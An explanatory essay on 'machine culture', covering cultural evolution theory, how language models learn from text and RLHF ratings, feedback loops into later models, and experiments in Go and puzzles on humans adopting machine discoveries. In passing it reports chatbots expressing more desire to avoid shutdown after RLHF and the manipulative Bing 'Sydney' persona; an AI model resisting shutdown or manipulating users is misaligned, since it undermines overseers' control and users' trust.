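# Machine Culture: How AI Reshapes Human Culture and the Preferences Later Models Learn

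## How culture evolves and how language models learn from it

Machine culture is culture that intelligent machines generate or pass on. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) set it out as a subject for research. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write and from how people judge their answers, and people pick up words, facts and opinions from the models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, and Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced that milestone in August.

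Researchers on cultural evolution mostly use the definition of culture from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reports that they meant information that can affect what individuals do and that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. Individuals hold culture in this sense. Knowing how to make a Cornish pasty is a cultural trait, while "Cornish culture" is a summary of traits that many people in Cornwall hold.

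The definition covers beliefs, attitudes, skills, norms and languages, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) also includes desires and values, which matter most for what later models learn to favour. Richerson and Boyd's phrase about members of the same species now looks a little dated. Brinkmann and colleagues instead write "other individuals", which could include a chatbot.

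### Variation, transmission, selection and drift

Bakers in the same town might make sponge cake in different ways. Some cream the butter and sugar first, some put everything in one bowl, and a few use oil. This coexistence of different traits is called variation. Transmission is the passing of a trait from one person to another, as when a daughter learns her father's method, a neighbour asks for the recipe, or someone finds one in a library book.

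Cultural selection occurs when people adopt some practices more than others. Home cooks, for example, learn far more recipes than they use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in describing a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009). Most recipes turn out too fussy or too bland to make more than once or twice. The few that cooks keep making spread because guests taste them and ask about them.

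Drift is change by chance. Suppose only three households in a town use oil in their sponge, and two of them move away. Oil sponge is now rarer, though nobody judged it worse. Such accidents can eliminate a good recipe in a small group, whereas they mostly cancel out in a large city.

Darwin himself thought this sort of reasoning applied beyond organisms. In *The Descent of Man* he called the survival of favoured words natural selection, and meant it literally. But culture differs from genes in ways that matter here. Copying is loose, for one thing. Someone who eats a slice of sponge and tries to make it at home will probably arrive at a different recipe, or will simply use one they already knew. Someone who has cooked Indian food for years can taste an unfamiliar dal and produce something close to it without ever seeing the recipe, because they know the usual ingredients and methods. The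 anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that much of culture is stable for this reason. People rebuild what they meet out of shared background, and their versions tend towards the same few outcomes, which he called attractors. (A language model asked for a sponge recipe does something comparable. It usually assembles one from patterns across thousands of recipes, with no single original.)

Human genes pass only from parents to children, but culture also passes from teachers and other elders, and between people of the same age. Culture changes faster when it passes between peers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. People tend to copy prestigious people, the majority, and certain kinds of content, such as emotionally charged stories or information about who gets on with whom.

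Some scholars think the evolutionary vocabulary does more harm than good. Fracchia and Lewontin (1999), whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that describing it in these terms leaves out power relations and particular histories. This objection has some force for AI, where a handful of companies decide what a model trains on, and a historian could explain such a decision without mentioning selection. Still, most researchers in the field assume only that they can count the traits in a population, watch the counts change, and explain the change by how individuals learn, none of which requires a cultural equivalent of the gene.

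### Inherited standards

Dual inheritance theory is the best established approach within the field. People inherit through two channels, genes and social learning, and the theory describes how each affects the other. Its models allow for inaccurate copying and for learning from several people. They also allow for people acquiring cultural traits one after another over a lifetime, so that what they learn early can affect what they take up later.

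The most important consequence for machine culture is that the standard by which people choose among cultural traits is itself partly cultural. The baker's standard for choosing recipes is partly biological, such as a liking for sugar, and partly learned, such as the belief that a sponge should be tall, that using oil is a shortcut, or that a six-egg recipe is showy. The learned part spreads from person to person or dies out, as recipes do.

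A preference can spread through culture even when it lowers reproductive success. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article discusses how Italian women came to prefer small families by learning from their peers, although smaller families meant fewer descendants. On the model it describes, the new preference could replace the old one only if women were disposed to acquire it when few people around them held it.

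People can also pass on that readiness to others. Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) modelled a population in which the traits people transmit include openness and conservatism, and a person's openness affects what else they acquire.

People's preference for one trait over another therefore only partly explains why it spread more, because the preference also has a history. Anything that changes a preference, such as a parent, a school or a chatbot, can affect many later choices, including choices about things it never mentioned.

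### How developers train a language model

Training usually begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large amount of text, and a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If nine recipes in ten continue "cream the butter and the" with "sugar", the model learns to give "sugar" a probability of roughly 90 percent there.

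In pretraining, language models thus learn about culture roughly in proportion to how much people wrote about each part of it. This written record can differ greatly from what people do or believe, since it omits, for example, bakers who never post a recipe.

After pretraining, a language model can continue documents but is not very good at answering questions. Developers commonly train it next on example answers and then on preference data. To collect preference data, a developer shows a rater one request and two answers, and the rater picks the better answer. The rater may be a contractor, an ordinary user, or another AI model that follows written guidelines. Each comparison provides very little information, but developers collect a great many of them.

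Nobody could have people judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers build a stand-in. A reward model is a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, a score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. By the Bradley-Terry rule, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

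P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose answer A scores 2.5 and answer B scores 1.5. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the rule predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 10 and 9 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. To train the reward model, developers start with the raters' choices and look for the scores that would make those choices most probable.

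A gap of 1 can come from very different groups of raters. Every rater may have been torn and leaned slightly towards A, or 73 raters in 100 may have firmly wanted A while the other 27, who grew up with other manners or another religion, just as firmly wanted B. A reward model with no information about who the raters were gives the same score in both cases.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because otherwise training tends to produce odd answers that score well but read badly. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, and for mathematics and code they often reward answers that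 a program can check. Under either variant, questions without a checkable answer, including those about values, are still judged by somebody's preferences.

Dual inheritance matters here because a rater who marks an answer as preachy, too blunt, or nicely balanced is applying a standard partly learned from other people. If raters now learn some of that standard from chatbots, then earlier models have influenced the scores that shape later ones.

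### The loop in four links

Written out, the loop has four links:

1. Model output: a model puts text, advice and judgments into circulation.
2. Uptake by people: some people adopt some of it, as a turn of phrase, a habit, a belief or a standard.
3. New texts and ratings: those people write, publish and rate answers, and what they adopted affects what they produce.
4. Successor model: developers train a later model on data that includes those texts and ratings.

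Suppose a chatbot gives most people who ask for a sponge cake recipe one with vanilla in it. Some of them bake it and like it, and a few come to think that a sponge without vanilla is missing something. They post their version on a blog, or they rate a recipe without vanilla as the worse of two answers. A developer trains the next model on these posts and ratings, and that model suggests vanilla slightly more often.

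The loop can break at any of these points. People may ignore the recipe, or bake it once and forget it. They may never write about baking. A developer may filter out the blog, or may have so much older text that one year's blogs have little effect on the model. Even strong evidence for one link therefore doesn't show that the whole loop operates. An experiment in which people repeat a chatbot's opinions is evidence of uptake, but it doesn't show whether those repeated opinions ever reach a training set.

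Developers can also train a model directly on an earlier model's output, without people in between. Doing so repeatedly can cause model collapse, the loss of rare content. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that populations of AI agents already meet the conditions for evolution by themselves. The agents vary because their underlying models and instructions differ. Traits pass from earlier models to later ones, or between agents during a task. Users and developers select agents by keeping those that work well. To study this process, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give or withhold resources. After each generation had played twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The paper presents this as an idealised picture of how companies release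 successive models.

### Homogenization and entrenchment

People who worry about the loop tend to conflate homogenization with entrenchment, though either can occur without the other. Homogenization means that the people, texts or outputs in a population become more alike. Entrenchment means that a belief or value becomes hard to displace, whether or not everyone shares it.

In a hypothetical town, every baker uses the same recipe simply because it is the first search result. Then a better recipe appears, and each year one in ten of the bakers still using the old one tries the new one and keeps it. After seven years, more than half the bakers have switched. They had all used the old recipe only because they had not come across a better one.

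In one hypothetical village, 90 percent of bakers use butter, and in another, 90 percent use oil. Each new baker looks at three local bakers at random and does what most of them do. In the butter village, the chance that at least two of the three use butter is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2 percent. If newcomers replace all the old bakers, butter use rises from 90 to 97.2 percent in one generation and to 99.8 percent in the next. Oil use rises just as fast in the other village. Across both villages, methods are as varied as before, half butter and half oil. But a baker who brings a better method to either village will see it disappear, because hardly any newcomer will see it used by two of the three bakers they look at.

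The arithmetic is a simplified version of a known result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives conformity as an example of an individual habit that can create and preserve differences between groups. In a model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henrich and Boyd (1998) found that conformity can also keep a common trait common when individuals copy poorly, because following the majority corrects for individual errors. The Italian families needed the opposite, a willingness to learn from a minority.

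Homogenization and entrenchment also call for different evidence. Researchers can measure homogenization by comparing how varied a set of essays or opinions is at two dates. To test for entrenchment, they need to introduce an alternative, such as a better recipe or a good argument, and see whether anyone changes what they do or believe. Lock-in is the usual word for the extreme of both, where one set of beliefs or values is dominant and persists against contrary evidence or argument. A study that finds essays growing more alike has found homogenization, but researchers would need a further test to tell whether there is lock-in.

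## The machine culture proposal: AI as a source, carrier and selector of culture

Brinkmann and colleagues, fifteen researchers from fields including psychology, economics and computer science, proposed studying AI as part of cultural evolution. They published the proposal in *Nature Human Behaviour* as a Perspective, a format for argued overviews. The paper reports no new experiments, and they call the predictions in its summary table "tentative conjectures".

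"Machine Culture" mainly claims that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection at the same time. It suggests that Europe went through something similar between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China brought new ways of fighting (variation), the printing press a new way of passing on ideas (transmission), and the revival of Classical ideals a new standard for art (selection). The paper argues that culture changes quickly and substantially when such shifts coincide.

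### What machines do to each process

Brinkmann and colleagues give image generators as one example of how AI produces cultural variation. When a user asked OpenAI's DALL-E for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, it drew one by combining two concepts it had learned. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read, so Brinkmann and colleagues expect them to combine ideas from communities that have little contact, such as distant scientific fields. Programs that learn by trial and error, like the Go player AlphaGo, may find solutions that are alien to human culture. Cheap machine art could crowd people out of creative work or bring in people who can't draw.

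It is less clear how far a generator can get beyond its sources, since it works with concepts that people defined. In one attempt cited by Brinkmann and colleagues, Elgammal and colleagues (2017) trained an image system to avoid established styles. People rated its pictures as more creative than works by prestigious living artists.

Chatbots are an example of cultural transmission. They store knowledge like books and answer questions like teachers. This could reduce drift, because a practice could survive even if the last person who knows it has no pupils. But chatbots also pass on biases, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. If a community has written little that a model could learn from, a chatbot's copy-editing may remove what is distinctive about its members' writing.

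Humans and machines also have different biases, so a mixed population might preserve culture that humans alone would drop, or it might lose more of that culture each time it passes between human and machine.

The example of AI as a selector is recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. A shop's system might offer running gear to someone who has bought running shoes, or offer one customer a book that another customer with similar purchases liked. Other systems suggest whom to follow, date or work with, and so affect whom people learn from. On Twitter, now X, the "who to follow" suggestions mostly helped accounts that were already popular.

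Recommender systems can change people's standards as well as what they read, even though they add no new cultural traits. Companies usually tune them to keep users engaged, which favours morally charged posts. People who see many such posts can come to overestimate how much others approve of outrage.

### Three levels of selection

Machines such as recommender systems select what humans learn, and humans also select how machines behave, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Brinkmann and colleagues compare RLHF to a class in which the model hands in several solutions and a human teacher picks the best. The results can be unexpected, and they cite evidence that RLHF made chatbots endorse political views more strongly and express more desire to avoid being shut down. They also worry that raters will favour stories that fit human intuition over true ones, and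 that models will learn to produce very believable myths.

People select machines in less formal ways too. Developers decide which texts go into training, and customers choose one product over another because it is cheaper or easier to use.

Finally, humans and machines compete for the same work. A firm may replace a translator with a cheaper program. This need not end the human activity, since people still run for sport although they have cars. People may also prefer a human even where a machine does the job better. Readers have judged machine-written messages more empathic than human ones, but they may feel differently once they learn that a machine wrote them, because they value empathy partly for the effort it takes someone.

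### The feedback cycle in the 2023 paper

The paper already describes most of the loop. Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that later models would train on a mixture of human and machine text, "forming part of a larger feedback cycle". They cited an estimate that workers on crowdsourcing platforms were already using models to write supposedly human texts. They feared that a few dominant models, trained partly on machine text, would reduce cultural diversity and might suffer model collapse. They also feared the reverse, that personalised models would leave people without a shared view of the world. They suggested that people might prevent collapse through habits such as local conformity, which kept both methods in use in the villages of butter and oil bakers.

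This cycle runs through text. The paper also claims that machines shape what people prefer and that people's preferences shape machines, which together imply a route through ratings.

The paper doesn't estimate how strong either route is. It lists measuring algorithms' influence on culture as an open problem and mentions research on "filter bubbles" as a caution. Researchers first treated ranking algorithms as the decisive cause of what people saw online, but later found that users' own choices also mattered.

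### Agents or technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as agents, and compares them instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A baker who buys flour needs to know only its price, which sums up harvests, transport and demand but leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model is a similarly incomplete summary of what people have written, but users can rework it, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

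Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from this, though they saw no reason in principle why one could not become an agent. That judgment has become outdated faster than the rest of their argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) count agentic systems among the forms of AI that the public sees. Evans was also one of the 2025 article's four authors. The 2026 paper still classifies AI as a cultural and social technology, but it also calls a model a new actor that is rewriting culture.

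The loop doesn't depend on which label is right. A price isn't an agent, yet it affects what farmers plant, and the harvest affects the next price. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how grading changed the grain sold in nineteenth-century Chicago. The market there sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. Owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a better grade, and kept the difference in price.

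Farrell and Shalizi also point out that loops run at different speeds. Developers can update a recommender system often, but the largest language models cost so much to train that developers train them only at long intervals. The loop from people's writing back into a chatbot should therefore be slower than the one through a social media feed.

The choice of label matters more when asking where new values come from. If models only reorganise what people have written and rated, a value that chatbots spread came from somebody, and one can ask whose it was and who gained. If models are sources of culture in their own right, some values may have no human author. The chatbots that expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after RLHF look like an example, as their developers hadn't intended it. A defender of the technology view could reply that markets also produce results nobody intended. Farrell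 and colleagues mention the central banks that watched a few summary figures before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market.

The two views also suggest different remedies. Farrell and colleagues look to institutions like those that grew up around earlier technologies, such as editors and libel law for print, or deposit insurance for banks. Someone who thinks of models as agents will first want to know what goals the models have.

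Farrell and colleagues are undecided on whether models make culture more uniform. Models are more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare, which could homogenize culture. But developers could build groups of models with different perspectives and have them debate one another.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the agent view furthest. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer serves them and they can't tell. Sahoo argues that people notice when they lose a job, but that someone whose values have shifted judges the shift by the new values.

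Sahoo's main example is Sydney, the volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Reports of it spread through news articles and social media, which developers could later use as training data. Researchers then found they could easily prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. Sahoo says the training loop, not humans, spread the persona. But journalists and users wrote the articles and posts, so the case fits the ordinary loop, which includes people, better than one in which AI has displaced them.

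Sahoo also proposes an index of human influence, a weighted sum of the human share of popular works, the human share of decisions about what to distribute, the amount of contact between humans, and the diversity of AI output. The human share of popular works could mislead, because if every baker in a town wrote up a chatbot's sponge recipe by hand, all the recipes would count as human work.

### Is cultural change Darwinian?

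Brinkmann and colleagues borrow their three terms from a field whose critics doubt that selection explains most cultural change. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, states the doubt with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Divided through by average fitness, it reads:

change in average z = cov(w, z) / w̄ + average change in transmission

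Here z is a trait, such as how complicated a person's songs are, w is the number of learners the person has, and w̄ is the average of w. cov(w, z) is positive when people with complicated songs attract more learners, and selection means that this covariance is not zero. The last term is the average difference in complexity between learners' songs and their teachers' songs.

Suppose one singer, whose songs score 8 for complexity, has three pupils, and another, whose songs score 4, has one. The singers' average is 6. If the pupils copied exactly, their average would be 7, because most of them chose the singer with the more complex songs. But each pupil forgets some of the surprising turns and replaces them with more obvious ones, which lowers each score by 2, so the pupils' average is 5. Selection raised the average by 1, but transmission lowered it by 2, so the songs became simpler even though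 most pupils chose the more complex ones.

Nettle simulated this with 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them without bias. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred complicated songs but simplified them even more strongly. Average complexity fell along almost identical curves in all three, so nobody could tell from the trend alone whether selection had caused it. Nettle thinks Darwin may have mistakenly inferred selection from such a trend when he attributed the survival of favoured words to natural selection.

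Experiments suggest that transformation plays a large part in shaping culture. In a transmission chain, one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. Everyone has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection, yet such chains have produced grammatical regularity and the rhythms common to human music. Eriksson and Coultas, whose study Nettle describes, separated selection from transformation by recording which stories people chose to read and how they changed them in retelling. They found that both processes favoured disgusting details.

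For AI, the same separation between selection and transformation would mean recording which answers people pick apart from how a model alters what it receives. A chatbot that polishes an essay transforms it, and selection happens only when the writer accepts or rejects the changes. RLHF is closer to selection because raters choose between answers, but the training also changes how the model answers requests that no rater saw.

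Another objection is that genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, while people usually have a problem in mind when they try something new. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024) gives the example of an early human who needs to see in the dark. The need brings fire to mind because both involve visibility, and this leads to the idea of carrying a burning stick. If good ideas often arise this way, selection has fewer bad ones to weed out. Gabora still calls cultural change evolution, but she defines evolution as cumulative, adaptive and open-ended change, a definition that doesn't require natural selection.

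Nettle also doubts that people inherit culture in any strict sense. Inheritance requires influence to run only from ancestor to descendant, but two researchers who send a draft back and forth influence each other repeatedly. Inheritance also requires a countable number of parents. Successive language models meet the first condition fairly well, since a later model can't influence an earlier one, but they meet the second poorly because each has learned from an enormous number of texts.

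Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but answer that variation, transmission and selection are still a useful framework, even if they do not come from distinct processes in people's minds or behaviour. They also concede some points to the critics in their definitions, counting guided exploration as a source of variation and noting that a trait can spread either because people prefer it or because they transmit it more faithfully.

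This is a fair defence of the terms as a way to classify what machines do, but it doesn't justify inferring selection from a trend. Nettle complains that people who start from the comparison with genes think of selection first, and this mistake is easy to make with chatbots. For example, a phrase may become common because models keep inserting it when they edit, even though no reader or rater particularly likes it.

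### How 2026 papers extend the proposal

Joel Leibo and Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, returned to the subject with new collaborators. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose analysing RLHF as cultural selection acting on AI, and simulating how culture spreads under recommender systems with different goals. They expect that feedback loops could homogenize culture or entrench particular norms, but do not say which is more likely. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leans towards entrenchment, suggesting that models could preserve present-day norms by reproducing them worldwide and so shaping the data later models learn from. It treats the effect on diversity as an open question.

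Some extensions are more speculative. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that selection could come to act on pairs of a person and an AI system. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) points out that a language model choosing its next token resembles a general model of cultural evolution, since both assign a probability to each option. This may let researchers describe people and language models with the same mathematics, but it doesn't show that they learn in the same way.

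Guilbeault and colleagues examine the use of language models for prediction. Researchers have used a model trained on text from one period to simulate political partisans, and it forecast arguments that real partisans made in later crises. Used this way, the model reflects culture. Once millions of people consult such models, the models also shape culture, and forecasts that leave out their influence should get worse. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which knowing a particle's position more precisely limits how precisely one can know its momentum. This is only an analogy, because a forecaster could in principle include the model's influence, whereas Heisenberg's limit is unavoidable.

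Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, use "machine culture" differently, to mean the cultural patterns in a model's own output. They gave American and Chinese models eight tasks on which Americans and East Asians tend to differ, in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. Neither the model's country of origin nor the language reliably predicted the answers. On some emotional tasks the models gave uniformly cheerful replies, which Hu and colleagues attribute to RLHF. But they tested only finished models, and to isolate the effect of RLHF they would have had to compare the same model before and after it.

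In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) offer the most practical amendment. They argue that machine-generated language can change a community even if nobody trains another model, because people repeat it to one another and institutions adopt it. This social loop also determines what later training data will contain. They distinguish a regularity, which is common, from a norm, which people hold each other to. Including vanilla in a sponge cake is a regularity if most recipes do it, and it becomes a norm when people tell a baker who left it out that she has made a mistake.

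They also ask for a baseline, an estimate of how popular vanilla would have become without chatbots. Vanilla might have been growing more popular before chatbots existed, so a rise after their arrival is not enough to show that chatbots caused it.

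## When machine discoveries enter human practice and stay there

The board game Go is the best-documented case of people learning from a machine something that no person had taught it. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. Nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of the possible games, so players have long relied on standard sequences of moves and proverbs from earlier generations.

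AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, started from that tradition by learning to reproduce moves from a large database of human games, then played against itself. In self-play, a program tries moves that look promising but uncertain, checks whether they lead to a win, and adjusts itself to play the successful ones more often, regardless of whether they look human. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the two are always evenly matched.

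In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. At move 37 of the second game it placed a stone further from the edge than was customary at that stage. It estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. Brinkmann and colleagues note in their 2023 proposal that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. It rediscovered human strategies, so much of the tradition was evidently sound, but it also found better ones that centuries of play had missed.

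### Seventy years of professional Go

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It rated the moves using KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the player's 52 percent, the player's move scores 97.

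Average quality was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. After 2016 this move suddenly came earlier, although one would expect it to come later as the stock of known sequences grows. New moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than familiar moves did, allowing for who was playing and how far the game had gone. Afterwards both kinds of move improved, but new ones improved more, and the gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

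Memorising the machine's moves does not seem to fully explain the players' improvement. The quality of human moves rose even among the 60 percent or so that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game had left all known sequences by move 21. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 moves from machine games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty remained. Players had begun making moves found in neither earlier human games nor the sampled machine games, though some may have come from other programs or from machine games outside the sample.

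Professionals also memorise. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. In the second game he followed a standard sequence of the AI era for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Lantz, in *go lives*, interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who said that Shin had learned the answers from KataGo. But Morse thought the main lesson from AI was more general, that a player can break off any standard sequence when the rest of the board justifies it. A player who has learned that will make moves they never saw a program play.

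### How much of the change was AlphaGo's?

Professional Go players all learned of AlphaGo at once, so there was no comparison group who had never heard of it. Shin and colleagues therefore leave open whether AI caused the increase in novel moves and whether those moves caused the improvement in play.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He concentrated on the first two moves, which largely determine the family of openings that follows. Their diversity had been falling since the mid-1980s and was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo. It rose moderately when the strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level. The rate for moves 3 to 5 rose and fell in a similar way.

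Beheim calls this a modest, short-lived disruption. However, change could have slowed again without the old openings coming back, if players switched to new ones and stayed with them. Later moves could also have kept changing after the first five settled down.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another, for example, whether a move in one corner affects several fights elsewhere. Professionals now keep more positions with these connections open than they did before 2016. The measure peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. It started rising after 2008, though, when Go programs were improving but still far weaker, so AlphaGo probably sped up the change without starting it.

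A machine can also add a good new move to a game yet make the players more alike, because they all adopt it. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had used more AI feedback chose, as a group, from a less diverse set of openings.

### A better strategy that people dropped

An experiment can supply the comparison group that Go lacks. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, recruited 177 people for a planning puzzle. Each saw six nodes joined by arrows and had 15 seconds to choose a route of eight moves. Following an arrow won 140 or 20 points, or lost 20 or 100. People tend to stop considering a route once they see a large loss on it, even when later gains would outweigh it. For example, losing 100 and then winning 140 twice earns 180 points, while winning 20 three times earns 60.

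Participants played in transmission chains of eight. Each watched the previous player's route, saw its score, and then chose their own route. The researchers made 800 puzzles and ran two chains on each, one with only people and one in which an algorithm played second. Avoiding large losses helped in half the puzzles and lowered scores in the other half. The algorithm performed about as well as a person overall but, unlike people, tended to explore routes that began with a loss. Nobody told participants whether they were watching a person or a machine.

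In the puzzles where the human habit lowered scores, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in the human-only chains. The next person's lead was about 13 points, which could be chance, and people later in the chain had no advantage.

People copied about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human routes with the same score. They didn't know which routes were a machine's, so prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. In the human-only chains, too, people copied less from routes with large losses than from other routes with the same score. They seem to have disliked the losses, and a little of the better strategy disappeared each time someone passed it on.

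### A better strategy that people kept

A chain is a harsh test because each learner sees only one example and has nothing to compare it with. The next experiment, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, used groups instead of chains so that learners could choose whom to copy.

A good strategy may be more likely to survive when people can choose whom to copy. Suppose a person who watches the strategy learns it 80 percent of the time. In a chain where each person learns only from the one before, the strategy is lost as soon as someone fails to learn it, so its chance of surviving four handovers is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Now suppose each generation has eight people, and each newcomer sees the scores of five people from the previous generation and copies the best. If six of the eight know the strategy, any five will include at least three who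 do, so every newcomer can copy someone who knows it, and about 80 percent of the new generation will learn it.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with 1,155 people in 30 populations. Each population had five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

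The puzzle was again a network, now with ten moves, and players saw only the links leading out of their current point. A player who took the best available reward at each step could earn up to 2,000 points, but one who accepted three losses of 50 at the start could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. The machines learned by trial and error, and they too first settled on taking immediate rewards and only later found the better strategy.

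From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player solve a network, repeated the solution, and then tried the same network themselves. After four rounds of this, they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch. No network came up again in a later round, so copying a route didn't help later and players had to learn the idea behind it.

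In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that had included machines, 90 percent of the first learners chose to copy a machine. Nine of these populations still had the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine. The other six learned it and then lost it. After learning from others, about 40 percent of participants in the populations with machines could also explain the strategy, writing that one should accept early losses, compared with 2 percent in the human-only populations.

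The advantage shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last. The two experiments also differed in more than the choice of teacher. The 2025 participants watched one teacher solve four networks and repeated each solution, while those in 2022 saw each route only once. The 2025 machines had also found the best strategy, whereas the researchers had built the 2022 algorithm to perform only about as well as a person. A simulation in the 2025 paper isolates the choice of teacher. Adding machines allowed a hard-to-find strategy to last when simulated learners copied the best performer they saw, but not when they copied someone at random.

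### Three conditions for lasting change

The 2025 paper sets three conditions for a machine discovery to change human practice permanently. First, the discovery must be hard enough that people would rarely make it themselves. In pilot versions of the experiment with easier puzzles, participants worked out the best strategy without help, so the machines added nothing. Brinkmann and colleagues think most AI in education and research also fails this condition, because it passes on strategies that people already have.

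People must also be able to learn the discovery and teach it. Other pilot experiments failed because the strategy required a long, exact series of moves. Outside the laboratory, the paper's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. As of 2025, biologists used its predictions but hadn't gained new intuitions from it, so the skill would be lost if the program disappeared. The need to learn and teach a discovery is easier to meet in a large population, because a few skilled people can keep a difficult practice going until others learn it.

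Finally, people must be able to see that the discovery works better, and they must care that it does. In the 2022 experiment, participants saw the scores, but their dislike of losses partly outweighed that evidence. Reputation can also outweigh results. Beheim describes a reply in one Go opening that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. It soon vanished from professional play after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it a poor move in 1996.

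### Moves and values

Even so, a new move may change how people think about Go, but it can't change the rule that whoever surrounds more of the board wins. If Go Seigen was wrong about that reply, someone could show it by playing the reply again and winning. The networks also had a score, and participants earned more money for a higher one.

A moral or aesthetic preference has no comparable test. If a chatbot persuades bakers that a sponge needs vanilla, they have no score to check the claim against. They can only judge by whether they like the result, and the chatbot may have changed what they like. Some disputes about values depend on facts, such as whether a rule helps a group cooperate, and a machine could discover facts of this kind that people can check. Someone still has to decide whether cooperation is worth having and what to give up for it.

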